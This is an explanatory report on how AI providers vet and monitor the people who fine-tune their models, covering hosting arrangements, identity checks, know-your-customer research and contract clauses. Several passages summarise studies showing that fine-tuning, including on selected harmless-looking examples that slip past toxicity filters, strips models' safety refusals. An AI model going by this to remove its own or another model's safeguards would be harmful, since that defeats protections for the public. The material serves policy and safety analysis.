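# How model providers oversee the people who fine-tune their models: monitoring and information rights

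## How models reach fine-tuners and what the provider can see

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a comparatively small set of examples so that it does a particular job better, such as sorting insurance claims or answering in a company's house style. The person or organisation that changes the model's behaviour in this way, the fine-tuner, usually works on a model built by a provider, a company that develops models and supplies them to others. Some providers keep the model on their own servers throughout, while others give the fine-tuner the file of numbers that makes it up.

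Providers try to keep some control over fine-tuning and its results by vetting customers, writing conditions into agreements, checking training data and tuned models, monitoring how people use those models, and cutting off accounts. Banks and venture investors, too, can only partly observe the conduct of the people they fund, a problem economists have long modelled. For AI models, how much a provider can observe depends first on whose computers hold the training data and the tuned model.

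*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that fine-tuners range from individuals to large corporations, and their number is likely to grow. A provider cannot foresee every modification, and a fine-tuner may know too little about the underlying model to judge the risk of its changes.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine the text it produces. In supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuner writes examples that each pair a prompt with the desired response. A training program runs the prompts through the model, measures how much the output differs from the desired response, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. One pass through the whole set of examples is called an epoch. The set can be very small. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for its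 customers, gives a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples.

Full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model and produces a complete new copy. Couch (2026), in *You probably don’t want to fine-tune*, notes that this takes more computing power and can teach harder tasks, but also makes the model more likely to lose general abilities.

The cheaper option is to train an adapter, a small add-on file of weights that modifies the original model without replacing it. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the tuned model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a "rank" of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the original.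 *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) cites an analysis by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which rank-16 adapters usually did well and rank-64 adapters nearly matched full fine-tuning.

An adapter is useless without the model it was made for, so a provider that keeps the original weights private controls the use of every adapter trained on them. If the original weights are public, people can share a fine-tuned model by passing on only the adapter, which is a small file.

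### Misuse, and damage that nobody intended

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model, fine-tuned or not, to cause harm. Unsafe modification is fine-tuning that weakens a model's safeguards or adds a dangerous capability, whether or not anyone intended this. Someone who trains away a model's refusals to get advice on chemical weapons does both, but each can also occur alone. A fraudster can misuse a model by fine-tuning it to write like a particular bank, without weakening its safeguards. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of unsafe modification without misuse, in which a developer customises a model for a school app without realising that the tuning also removed its safety measures.

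*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) provided evidence that this could happen by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the responses. After one epoch on Alpaca, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. The rates after training on Dolly were somewhat lower, at 23.9% and 12.1% respectively. More aggressive training settings generally led to more harmful responses. Training on deliberately harmful examples had a much larger effect.

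Later experiments have mostly confirmed the result and made it more specific. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned two small open models on the same two collections, five times each with different random seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. The share rose substantially in every case, but it varied with the seed. One model, tuned the same way on the same data, fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. The researchers then replaced the human-written answers in the training data with answers generated by one of the models. Training that model on its own answers did far less damage, which suggests that the damage comes from what is new in the data rather than from the mechanics of training.

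Some harmless examples weaken a model's safeguards much more than others. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues, who picked 100 harmless examples whose effect on the weights resembled that of harmful ones. Tuning on those examples raised the success rate of attacks on the model to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that take sound as input, with attacks succeeding up to 87% of the time after tuning on selected examples. Qi and colleagues had foreseen that an attacker could strip the safeguards using a training set with nothing objectionable in it. Filters that look for toxic content are a poor defence because harmless examples that degrade safety can evade them, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) observes.

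Selecting training data can also make models safer. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how strongly they push a model towards compliance. Models tuned on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples ended up safer than the originals. So a party that can see the training data and has the right tool may be able to warn an honest fine-tuner before any harm is done.

One result here differs from the rest. Plaut studied agents, which are models that take actions through software tools. He first trained four open models to act safely on simulated tasks, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files, and then trained them again only for helpfulness. On average, the models kept 84% of the safety gain. Most of the tasks were legitimate but risky requests, so the experiment tested whether models acted carefully more than whether they refused. Plaut presents the work as a new line of analysis,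 not a contradiction of the chat results. Still, it is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning always removes safeguards. Qi, Fraser and Plaut also drew their main results from small open models or a hosted model from 2023, so their percentages should not be applied to the largest current systems.

### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the provider hosts everything. An OpenAI customer uploads a file of examples, and OpenAI trains the model on its own machines and tests the result. OpenAI may refuse to release the model, but otherwise the customer can send prompts to it. The customer never holds the weights. Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service, also fit this arrangement because Google is both the developer and the host.

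A cloud host is a company that runs another firm's model on its own servers and deals with the customer directly. For example, Amazon hosts Anthropic's Claude on Bedrock, and Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Foundry. The same information exists as before, but the host holds it, and the developer learns what the host passes on.

Other services train a model for the customer and then let the customer download the weights. When Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker in October 2025, customers could train adapters for open-weight models on the company's servers and then download the adapters. The company running such a service may not have developed the model, and a developer whose weights are already public may not know about the fine-tuning.

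Finally, with open weights, the fine-tuner downloads the model and trains it on machines the fine-tuner owns or rents. Fraser and Plaut obtained Meta's Llama models and several models from the French company Mistral this way.

These arrangements differ sharply in what they technically allow a provider to see and do. An agreement can restrict the provider further, and a provider may never look at what it can access.

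| | Hosted by the provider | Hosted by a cloud host | Hosted training, downloadable weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuner's identity** | Yes, as far as the account details are true | Host: yes. Provider: only if the host shares it | Training service: yes. Original developer: not if it is a separate firm | No; at most a record of the download |
| **Training data** | Yes | Host: yes. Provider: only if the host shares it | Training service: yes | No |
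| **Tuned model** | Yes, and can test it | Host: yes. Provider: only through the host | Training service: yes, up to the download; later changes are invisible | Only if the fine-tuner publishes it |
| **Prompts and outputs** | Yes, for as long as it keeps them | Host: yes. Provider: only if the host shares them | Only for use on the service itself | No |
| **End users** | Indirectly, through the fine-tuner's traffic | Indirectly, and at one further remove | No, once the model runs elsewhere | No |
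| **Can still intervene** | Yes: block the model, suspend the account | Host: yes. Provider: by way of the host | Before the download; afterwards only by legal means | Only by legal means |

The row on end users shows weak visibility in every column. Even a provider that hosts everything sees only prompts from the fine-tuner's account. If the fine-tuner runs an app with a hundred thousand users, one abusive user's prompts look like everyone else's unless the fine-tuner labels the traffic by user. The fine-tuner knows its users far better than the provider does, so a provider that wants to know more has to ask the fine-tuner.

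Henderson and colleagues argued in January 2024 that hosted fine-tuning makes closed models nearly as risky as open ones, because customers could break the safeguards of either just as easily. Their experiments support the claim about safeguards for the models of that time. But hosting still gives a provider more oversight, because it can retest a tuned model later, read the logs if its terms allow, and switch the model off, none of which it can do when someone else holds the weights. The researchers acknowledge that closed models may be better suited to future protections, with some loss of privacy.

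### The market in late 2026

When Henderson and colleagues wrote, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. OpenAI has since begun to phase out its fine-tuning service. According to its published timeline, OpenAI stopped accepting new jobs on 7 May 2026 from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

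Existing tuned models stay in service only as long as their base models. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, along with all tuned versions of them, on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use the tuned model for about a week, although OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity beyond a shutdown date.

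OpenAI gave a commercial reason for closing self-serve fine-tuning. It told developers by email that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). NeuralTrust's *Is fine-tuning cheaper than prompting?* quotes the same passage. The passage does not mention safety, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI found fine-tuners too hard to oversee, whatever it may have thought privately.

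Sawers reported in May 2026 that other hosts still offered managed fine-tuning, including Google for Gemini through Vertex AI and Amazon for Claude through Bedrock. In February, Microsoft had extended its support for tuned OpenAI models beyond the end of OpenAI's own. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, says existing customers can keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the tuned versions until 31 March 2027. Tuned GPT-4.1 models will remain available for a year after training ends, according to the post. It also says that hundreds of customers have put trillions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) through tuned GPT-4o models. If those dates hold, Microsoft will be running tuned OpenAI models for months after OpenAI has switched off its own,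 and during that time it will be the company best placed to notice anything wrong with them.

The population of fine-tuners may be changing too. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that makes monitoring tools for AI systems. Voss thinks a small elite is training models more than ever, with dedicated teams and its own clusters of processors, while everyone else now works on prompts and tools and doesn't change the weights. This is one practitioner's impression rather than a count. If he is right, providers will have fewer fine-tuners to oversee, but those who remain will be more skilled and better able to train on machines that no provider can monitor.

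### Detection, prevention and displacement

OpenAI's withdrawal ends misuse through new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform. It may not reduce misuse overall, because adapter methods for open models remain fully available, as Sawers notes, and people with bad intentions can use those instead.

Any form of oversight can detect harm without preventing it. A check detects harm when it flags a harmful training file, a tuned model that has lost its safeguards, or a conversation about building a weapon. It prevents harm only if harm that would otherwise have happened does not. The check may only displace the harm, because the person it stops can open another account, try another provider or download an open-weight model, and carry on.

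Most published figures measure only detection. If a filter flags 95 of 100 harmful training files in a laboratory test, its detection rate on those files is 95%. That figure does not show how much harm the filter would prevent, which also depends on what providers do about the flags and whether rejected customers take their files elsewhere. The second is harder to find out, because a provider can see only what happens on its own servers.

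Displacement matters much less when the damage is accidental. The developer of the school app does not want a model that has lost its safeguards, so a warning is a reason to retrain it rather than look for a provider that checks less. A test can therefore prevent a good deal of unsafe modification by honest customers but do little about determined misuse, even if it detects both at the same rate.

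## Vetting fine-tuners before giving access

Before a provider sees any training data, it vets the applicant and decides whether to grant access, and how much. Vetting is aimed at people who intend harm, the group least likely to care that a tuned model has lost its safeguards. It does almost nothing to prevent accidents. The developer of the school app would show a real passport, describe the app truthfully, pass every check and then train the safeguards away without noticing. Williams and colleagues describe another risk that an identity check does not reveal, in which a fine-tuner improves a model's abilities for a legitimate purpose and the same abilities also help someone else do harm.

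### The steps of vetting

Vetting starts with checking the applicant's identity. According to OpenAI's customer guide *API Organization Verification*, individuals who need an identity check must present an original government document and, if asked, a selfie. OpenAI rejects photocopies and scans. A business gives its legal name and address and may have to supply a registration number, official documents and proof that the person applying is authorized to act for it.

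These checks establish that a document is probably genuine and that the person holding it resembles the photograph. They do not show whom that person works for, and someone with bad intentions can pay an acquaintance to take the selfie. OpenAI limits this by restricting how many organisations one person can verify. When it introduced the check in April 2025, one document could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. OpenAI now allows one account or organisation per person and may block people who try to verify more, so a banned customer who wants to return under a new account needs someone else to pass the check.

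If the applicant is a company, the provider also needs to know who owns it and whether the company or its owners are on a sanctions list. OpenAI says its review may include checks against business or tax records and "compliance or risk screening", but doesn't specify whether it traces owners. A sanctions check misses owners who are not on a list or who have put the company in someone else's name. Business registers can also be poor evidence. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) points out that the UK company register requires owners to declare themselves but not to prove what they declare. False entries get through, including one for a "Mr Jesus Christ" resident in Heaven. If an application matches such a register, the provider learns only that the applicant gave the same information to both.

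OpenAI may also ask a business what it does or how it intends to use the service. At the application stage the answer is unverified, and a competent fraudster will have a plausible one ready. The answer becomes more useful later, when the provider can compare it with the customer's conduct. If a customer said it would sort insurance claims and then uploads a training file full of malicious code, the mismatch is a reason to look more closely, even if the file alone might have passed as security research.

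The provider then decides how much to allow. OpenAI's most elaborate example is Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives people who defend computer systems help that ordinary users are refused. In its April 2026 announcement, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, OpenAI said that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added higher tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak, with tiers named Blue and Red.

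OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request to write a working attack on a publicly known software flaw. For an ordinary user, the default GPT-5.5 model either flags the conversation or declines and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks whether the flawed version is installed. OpenAI directs users who want more help to the trusted-access programme. It may ask applicants about their organisation, its security capabilities and the defensive work they want to do. It then decides whether to approve them based on their identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

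A tier is only as secure as its accounts, because anyone who takes over a trusted account gets its access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that from 1 September 2026, individual members had to log in with a passkey held on a physical device or return to standard access. Vetting identifies the person who applied but can't confirm who is using the account six months later. The passkey helps address that gap, but it does not stop a member who willingly hands over both the device and the login.

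Finally, the provider should check again when the use changes. OpenAI's approval for one product or workspace may not carry over to another, and trusted-access members who want a higher tier must authenticate further. In both cases, the customer's request prompts the check. If a company changes hands or starts using its existing access for a new purpose, there may be no such request, and the provider will learn of the change only if the agreement requires the customer to report it or monitoring detects it.

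### Which checks cover fine-tuning

OpenAI's verification guide refers to "certain products, features, models, or programs" and does not mention fine-tuning. A developer on its forum wrote in the thread *Cannot Access Business Tier or Fine-Tune GPT-4.1 / GPT-4o / o1* that, of the models customers could fine-tune, only o4-mini should require an identity check. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, described o4-mini as the only model available for reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well instead of training it to copy examples. These are users' accounts, and OpenAI could have changed the rules at any time. But if they are accurate, most customers could fine-tune a model without an identity check.

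The trusted-access programme is stricter, but it governs reduced refusals rather than fine-tuning. Approved members can switch on reduced refusals for a request, and OpenAI applies standard safeguards to GPT-6.1 Terra when a request does not invoke the programme. OpenAI makes that change itself, and the customer does no training. A reply in the forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) stated in April that OpenAI's documentation did not list any GPT-5-family model as open to fine-tuning. So OpenAI appears to have vetted people less closely for fine-tuning its older models than for reduced refusals on newer models, which they could not fine-tune.

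A security researcher whose work keeps triggering refusals has a legitimate reason to want a model without them, and might fine-tune the refusals away. Trusted access gives the researcher much of what they need, and OpenAI can still restore the safeguards. Trusted access cannot replace fine-tuning on a company's own data, but it removes one legitimate reason to modify a model unsafely.

Applicants whom OpenAI does not approve keep whatever access they already had, so a failed check would not by itself remove existing access to fine-tuning. The cut-off dates in OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning are not a form of vetting either. They depend on how recently a customer used the service, so an active customer keeps access longer than a new one, even if the active customer is a fraudster.

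### Know your customer, from banks to computing

The phrase "know your customer" comes from finance, where it means that a business must establish who its customers are before serving them. Findley, Gullo and colleagues trace the modern rules to a campaign that the United States and its allies began in the late 1980s, at first mainly against drug money and later also against terrorist financing. In 1989 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering. The rules then spread quickly. Among 61 jurisdictions, even those with the weakest rules in 2015 were stricter on paper than most of the strictest had been in 1990.

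Banks are supposed to apply these rules according to risk. An ordinary customer gets basic checks, while a customer from a country known for corruption, or in a trade prone to it, gets closer scrutiny. An AI provider's access tiers are based on the same idea.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending know-your-customer checks to companies that rent out the computing power needed to train AI models. The US government would set a threshold of computing power, adjusted over time, above which these companies would have to keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would also need enough expertise to run the scheme, and agreements with other countries to keep it effective. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud services.

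Egan and Heim chose the threshold to cover only the development of the most advanced models, so it exempts most fine-tuners. Training an adapter on a hundred examples takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to build the original model, yet it can be enough to remove the model's safeguards. A scheme that measures computing power will therefore miss most unsafe modification. To reach fine-tuners, a rule would have to depend on what they do to a model or on how dangerous the model already is.

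### Do firms carry out the checks?

Political scientists have tested whether businesses follow rules like these by studying firms that set up shell companies, a trade in which the rule is simple and breaking it is serious. A shell company has no real business of its own but can hold a bank account and property. Most are legal, but criminals like them because investigators can trace money only as far as the company unless someone has recorded who owns it. The international standard requires that authorities be able to find the owner, which in practice depends on the firms that set up companies asking customers for identity documents.

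In 2012, *Global Shell Games* reported an experiment in which Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants. They sent 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. They randomly assigned each email one of several forms. The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Others came from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement, or had links to Saudi Arabia and Muslim charities, which official guidance treats as a warning sign of terrorist financing. Some emails offered extra money for confidentiality, and some mentioned the rules or the penalties for breaking them.

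Across all the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. The international sample, which left out most of the American firms, shows how little the customer's profile mattered:

| Customer | No ID required | Some ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
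| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Offers to pay extra | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Mentions penalties | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |

A customer who looked corrupt was as likely as a Norwegian customer to get a company without showing any identification, and less likely to be asked for certified documents. The apparent terrorist had a harder time. Findley and colleagues conclude that many firms will break the rules for money, but their evidence is mixed. Offering extra payment made firms less likely to demand certified documents, but it did not increase the share that required no identification.

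The firms that never answered may have been screening out suspicious customers, which would make the system look much better. To check, the researchers wrote to them again under a new name, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too. A limitation that is harder to remove is that the researchers never bought a company, so they learned what firms said they would require, not what they would have demanded before completing a sale.

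American firms did especially badly, with only 10 of the 1,722 in the separate US sample asking for certified documents. Telling them that the US Internal Revenue Service enforced the disclosure rules cut the share of approaches that yielded a company without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%. Internationally, mentioning FATF penalties made no significant difference.

Where a firm was based mattered much more than who was asking. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens before finding one that required no identification, but only about eight in rich countries. Several countries that license and regulate these firms had near-perfect compliance. Findley, Nielson and Sharman conclude in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that compliance is highest where governments regulate and audit. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because countries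 were not assigned their laws at random, but it fits the American firms' response to a tax authority they had reason to fear.

Another decade of rule-making also brought no visible improvement. When the team repeated the exercise in 2020–21, 10% of approaches yielded a company without identification, compared with 8.7% in the first round. The two pools of firms differed, so the small rise means little. It matters more that the share did not fall, since many countries had tightened their laws in between. The FATF's own president complained in 2021 that most banks and supervisors "take a basic tick-box approach".

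*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) tested how banks vet customers, using real shell companies that the researchers had set up to look more or less risky. An earlier draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), reports 15,563 approaches to about 5,000 banks. The banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk customers, and the amount of business on offer made no difference either. The researchers suggest that large organisations process applicants by routine, even when the rules tell them to judge each one individually.

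### Providers with many small customers

Many of the shell-company sellers that replied asked for no document or for an inadequate one. An AI provider has an advantage over them because it can use software to require the right document every time, even from thousands of small customers, at little cost. This only works if the provider makes verification a requirement for fine-tuning.

Software is less help with telling risky customers from safe ones, which is the part that failed at the banks. Suppose a provider has 20,000 small customers, ten of whom intend harm, and its reviewers catch nine of the ten but wrongly suspect 2% of the rest. They will flag about 400 harmless customers along with the nine dangerous ones. Each of the 400 pays little, and investigating them properly may cost more than they bring in. The provider will be tempted to approve everyone or to reject whole countries and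 types of business, and neither involves much judgement about the individual applicant. It makes more sense to give everyone the same basic check and save human review for the few who ask for something dangerous, which is roughly how OpenAI's trusted access works.

Applicants can also improve their chances by trying more firms. In the international sample, approaches to formation firms succeeded 8.4% of the time on average. At that rate, if attempts are independent, a customer would need about 12 attempts on average and would have a 58% chance of succeeding within ten. Far fewer companies offer hosted fine-tuning, so each strict provider closes off a larger part of the market. But an applicant needs only one lax provider, and an open-weight model that anyone can download requires no application.

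A provider can test its vetting by submitting invented applications, some harmless and some with obvious warning signs, and counting how many of each kind it approves. If it approves both kinds at the same rate, it is collecting documents without assessing risk.

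## Writing monitoring and information rights into the agreement

The agreement between a provider and a fine-tuner determines what the provider may look at and what it may do about what it finds. Even when the provider trains the model itself and so holds the customer's training file, it has usually promised to keep that file confidential, so it needs a clause that lets it read the file for safety purposes. If the fine-tuner downloads the weights, the provider has almost no means of oversight other than the agreement.

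An information right entitles the provider to see or be told about something, such as the contents of a training file or a serious incident. A control right entitles it to act, for example by blocking a tuned model or suspending an account. A monitoring duty obliges it to look. AI companies tend to write agreements with many information and control rights but no monitoring duty.

### What each clause is good for

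A right to read the training data lets the provider stop an openly harmful job before training starts, or warn an honest fine-tuner whose examples are likely to weaken the safeguards. It offers little protection against a training set in which every example looks harmless.

A provider with the right to test the tuned model can detect the damage whatever caused it, as long as the tests cover the behaviour that changed. The clause should allow repeat tests after release and specify what happens when a model fails. For example, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), warned in an earlier version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that customers might still have to pay for a failed fine-tuning job if automated tests found the model's responses inconsistent with the developer's terms.

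Keeping logs of prompts and outputs lets a provider investigate complaints and find patterns. Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, and a check that examines one request at a time can miss the pattern. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, an organisation that has not switched on retention gets an error message when it sends a request to Claude Fable 5, a Covered Model. Because software enforces this requirement, a fine-tuner can't avoid it by doing nothing, as it could with a duty to file reports.

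Vetting does not cover what happens when a company later changes hands or finds a new use for its access, so the agreement can require the company to report a change of purpose. A fraudster will not comply, but the clause still lets the provider end the agreement over an undisclosed change of use, which is often easier to prove than harm.

Requiring the fine-tuner to report incidents lets the provider use what the fine-tuner knows about its own users. The agreement has to define an incident and set a deadline for reporting it, or the fine-tuner will decide for itself what to report and when. The agreement should also treat the fine-tuner more leniently if it reports promptly, because a fine-tuner will report as little as it can if every report leads to suspension.

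If the provider cannot see the data or the tuned model, it can ask for an audit by an independent firm. The auditor can inspect confidential records and tell the provider only whether the fine-tuner kept to the terms. Audits are expensive, though, and each one covers the model only as it was on a single date, so a fine-tuner who holds the weights can retrain the model afterward.

The fine-tuner's own customers usually have no agreement with the provider, so the provider asks the fine-tuner to impose the same rules on them and to answer for what they do. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement also lets OpenAI ask the fine-tuner to suspend the account of an end user who breaks the rules, and suspend the account itself if the fine-tuner does not act promptly. OpenAI can therefore stop one abuser without cutting off the fine-tuner's other users.

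Suspension stops the use of a hosted model at once. Deletion also removes the stored material, but it can destroy evidence. OpenAI promises in its agreement to delete customer content within 30 days of termination, except for abusive content. OpenAI may keep that content, and may share information about it after cutting a customer off, if the law requires this or if it is reasonably necessary to protect others.

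### Why a right to look may go unused

A provider's lawyers have good reason to write in a right to monitor without a duty to do so. Monitoring costs the provider money, much of the benefit goes to third parties who might otherwise be harmed, and the findings may force the provider to drop a paying customer. If it promised to monitor, it could also face complaints about everything it missed. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, reserve a right of this kind over outside applications that connect to ChatGPT, which OpenAI "may (but will have no obligation to)" review, refuse or remove.

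If a filter detects 95% of the harmful files it scans, but the provider runs it on a random 2% of training files, it will flag only 1.9% of all the harmful files (0.95 × 0.02). Running the filter on every file avoids this and costs fairly little, because software does the reading. But harmful files can still get through if nobody has to review what the filter flags.

It is also hard to see who would enforce a monitoring duty in an agreement of this kind. The only party besides the provider is the fine-tuner, who rarely wants closer monitoring. A person defrauded with the help of a tuned model is not a party to the contract. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) expressly rule out "third-party beneficiaries", outsiders who could make a claim under the agreement. An enforceable duty is more likely to come from legislation, or from a contract between two companies that both have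 something to lose, such as a provider and its cloud host.

### Thinking Machines Lab before and after the download

Thinking Machines Lab's service terms, last revised on 10 January 2026, cover training and use on its Tinker service. They give the company "the right (but not the obligation) to monitor" customers' content and use of the service, by automated or manual review, to assess compliance and for other safety purposes. This information right is broad because customer content includes training data, prompts and outputs.

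The agreement's explicit monitoring clause may conflict with another clause, which limits the company's use of customer content to what it needs to provide the service and comply with the law, and does not list safety review. The monitoring clause probably prevails, but a customer could cite the other clause to object to a review. OpenAI's agreement avoids this problem by including policy enforcement and abuse prevention among the permitted uses of content.

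The terms also give Thinking Machines no express right to test the tuned model. It may read a customer's prompts and the model's responses, but the monitoring clause doesn't mention the company sending its own prompts to check whether the safeguards survived tuning. The company's licence to "operate" models that customers bring with them covers only providing the service and complying with the law.

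Customers must report stolen passwords and unauthorised use of their accounts immediately, but they have no duty to report that a tuned model gave someone instructions for a weapon, or to announce a new purpose. If another company takes over a customer and uses the service in a materially different way, Thinking Machines may end the agreement, but it would have to notice the change in the traffic or hear about the takeover elsewhere.

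Thinking Machines has much stronger control rights. It may remove any customer content at its discretion. It may suspend access immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent or breaks the company's acceptable use policy. It may also terminate the agreement for any reason with written notice. Customers normally have 30 days after termination to retrieve their content and any downloadable weights, but not if the company terminated the agreement because they breached it.

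These rights end at the download, and the termination clause does not require the customer to destroy copies it has already taken.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated 15 July, covers the weights the company makes available and any modified version of them. It bans many uses, including fraud, malicious code, child sexual abuse material and weapons capable of mass casualties. Anyone who builds a product on the model is responsible for the conduct of the product's users. The builder must tell users about any known material limitations or risks, and must disclose that they are dealing with an AI system where the law requires it or the fact would matter to them. The policy ends with an email address for reporting incidents.

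The policy gives Thinking Machines no right to audit developers and does not require them to keep logs or report incidents to the company. Its ban on removing safety measures appears to apply only when the purpose is to do something else the policy forbids, so the developer of the school app would probably not breach it by removing the safeguards accidentally. After discovering the damage, the developer would have to warn the app's users of the risk but would not have to tell Thinking Machines. That seems a mistake for a provider that wants to learn from accidents, since honest developers are the most likely to report them if asked. It is a separate question whether a provider can enforce such terms, and it arises with all open-weight licences.

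These are standard terms. For hosted training, a large customer may negotiate an enterprise agreement that overrides them and could set tighter or looser reporting duties.

### How other companies' clauses compare

OpenAI's entries in the table below come from its May 2025 services agreement and its November 2026 service terms. OpenAI has since replaced the 2025 agreement. According to ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms, the 2026 version keeps both deletion within 30 days and three grounds for suspension. Amazon's entries come from its abuse-detection rules for Bedrock. The newer wording comes from the European Sovereign Cloud version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, and details may vary by region.

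| Clause | Thinking Machines Lab (hosted training) | OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | May monitor it by software or by hand | May use customer content to enforce policies and prevent abuse | Abuse-detection rules contain no specific right to read it |
| **Testing the tuned model** | No express right | Express right only for shared "GPTs" | Earlier wording refers to automated tests of responses |
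| **Log retention** | Only as long as the service or the law requires | Deletion within 30 days of termination, except abusive content | Up to 30 days for certain models |
| **Changed purpose** | May terminate after a takeover if use changes materially | Account details must stay current; no duty to report a new purpose | May ask about use at any sign of a violation |
| **Incident reports** | Stolen passwords and unauthorised account use | Unauthorised access | No duty to report unprompted |
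| **Third-party audit** | No right to audit the customer | No right to audit the customer; customer may request audits of OpenAI | Not in the abuse-detection rules |
| **Fine-tuner's customers** | Customer must not enable others to break the rules | Customer answers for end users and may have to suspend them | Customer answers for end users' data |
| **Suspension** | Immediate, on reasonable determination of listed risks | Legal requirement, breach or security emergency | Breach, or failure to answer AWS |

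As the table shows, OpenAI's terms provide for testing more clearly for GPTs than for fine-tuned models, even though fine-tuning alters a model more deeply. GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users customise without training, for example by adding instructions. Anyone who shares one gives OpenAI an express licence to test it. The service terms have no section on fine-tuning, but OpenAI does test tuned models before release, presumably under its general right to use content to prevent abuse.

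Where inspection rights exist, they favour the customer. OpenAI's customers can ask once a year for independent audit reports on its security. Thinking Machines' customers can, where US privacy law requires it, take reasonable steps to check how the company handles personal data. Neither company has a matching right to send an auditor to its customers. This matters little while the provider hosts everything and can check for itself. But when a customer downloads the weights, Thinking Machines can't see how they are used and has no right to send an auditor to find out.

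Amazon's right to ask questions is modest but well designed. If its software detects a possible violation, AWS may email the customer to ask how they use the service, and may suspend a customer who does not reply. The possibility of suspension gives customers a reason to answer, which a clause that merely invites reports does not, though their answers may still be false.

OpenAI also gives businesses a financial reason to leave safety features on, even if it never looks at their accounts. It promises to cover customers' losses from certain claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. This incentive has no bearing on fraudsters or on harms unrelated to intellectual property.

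### When a cloud host stands in between

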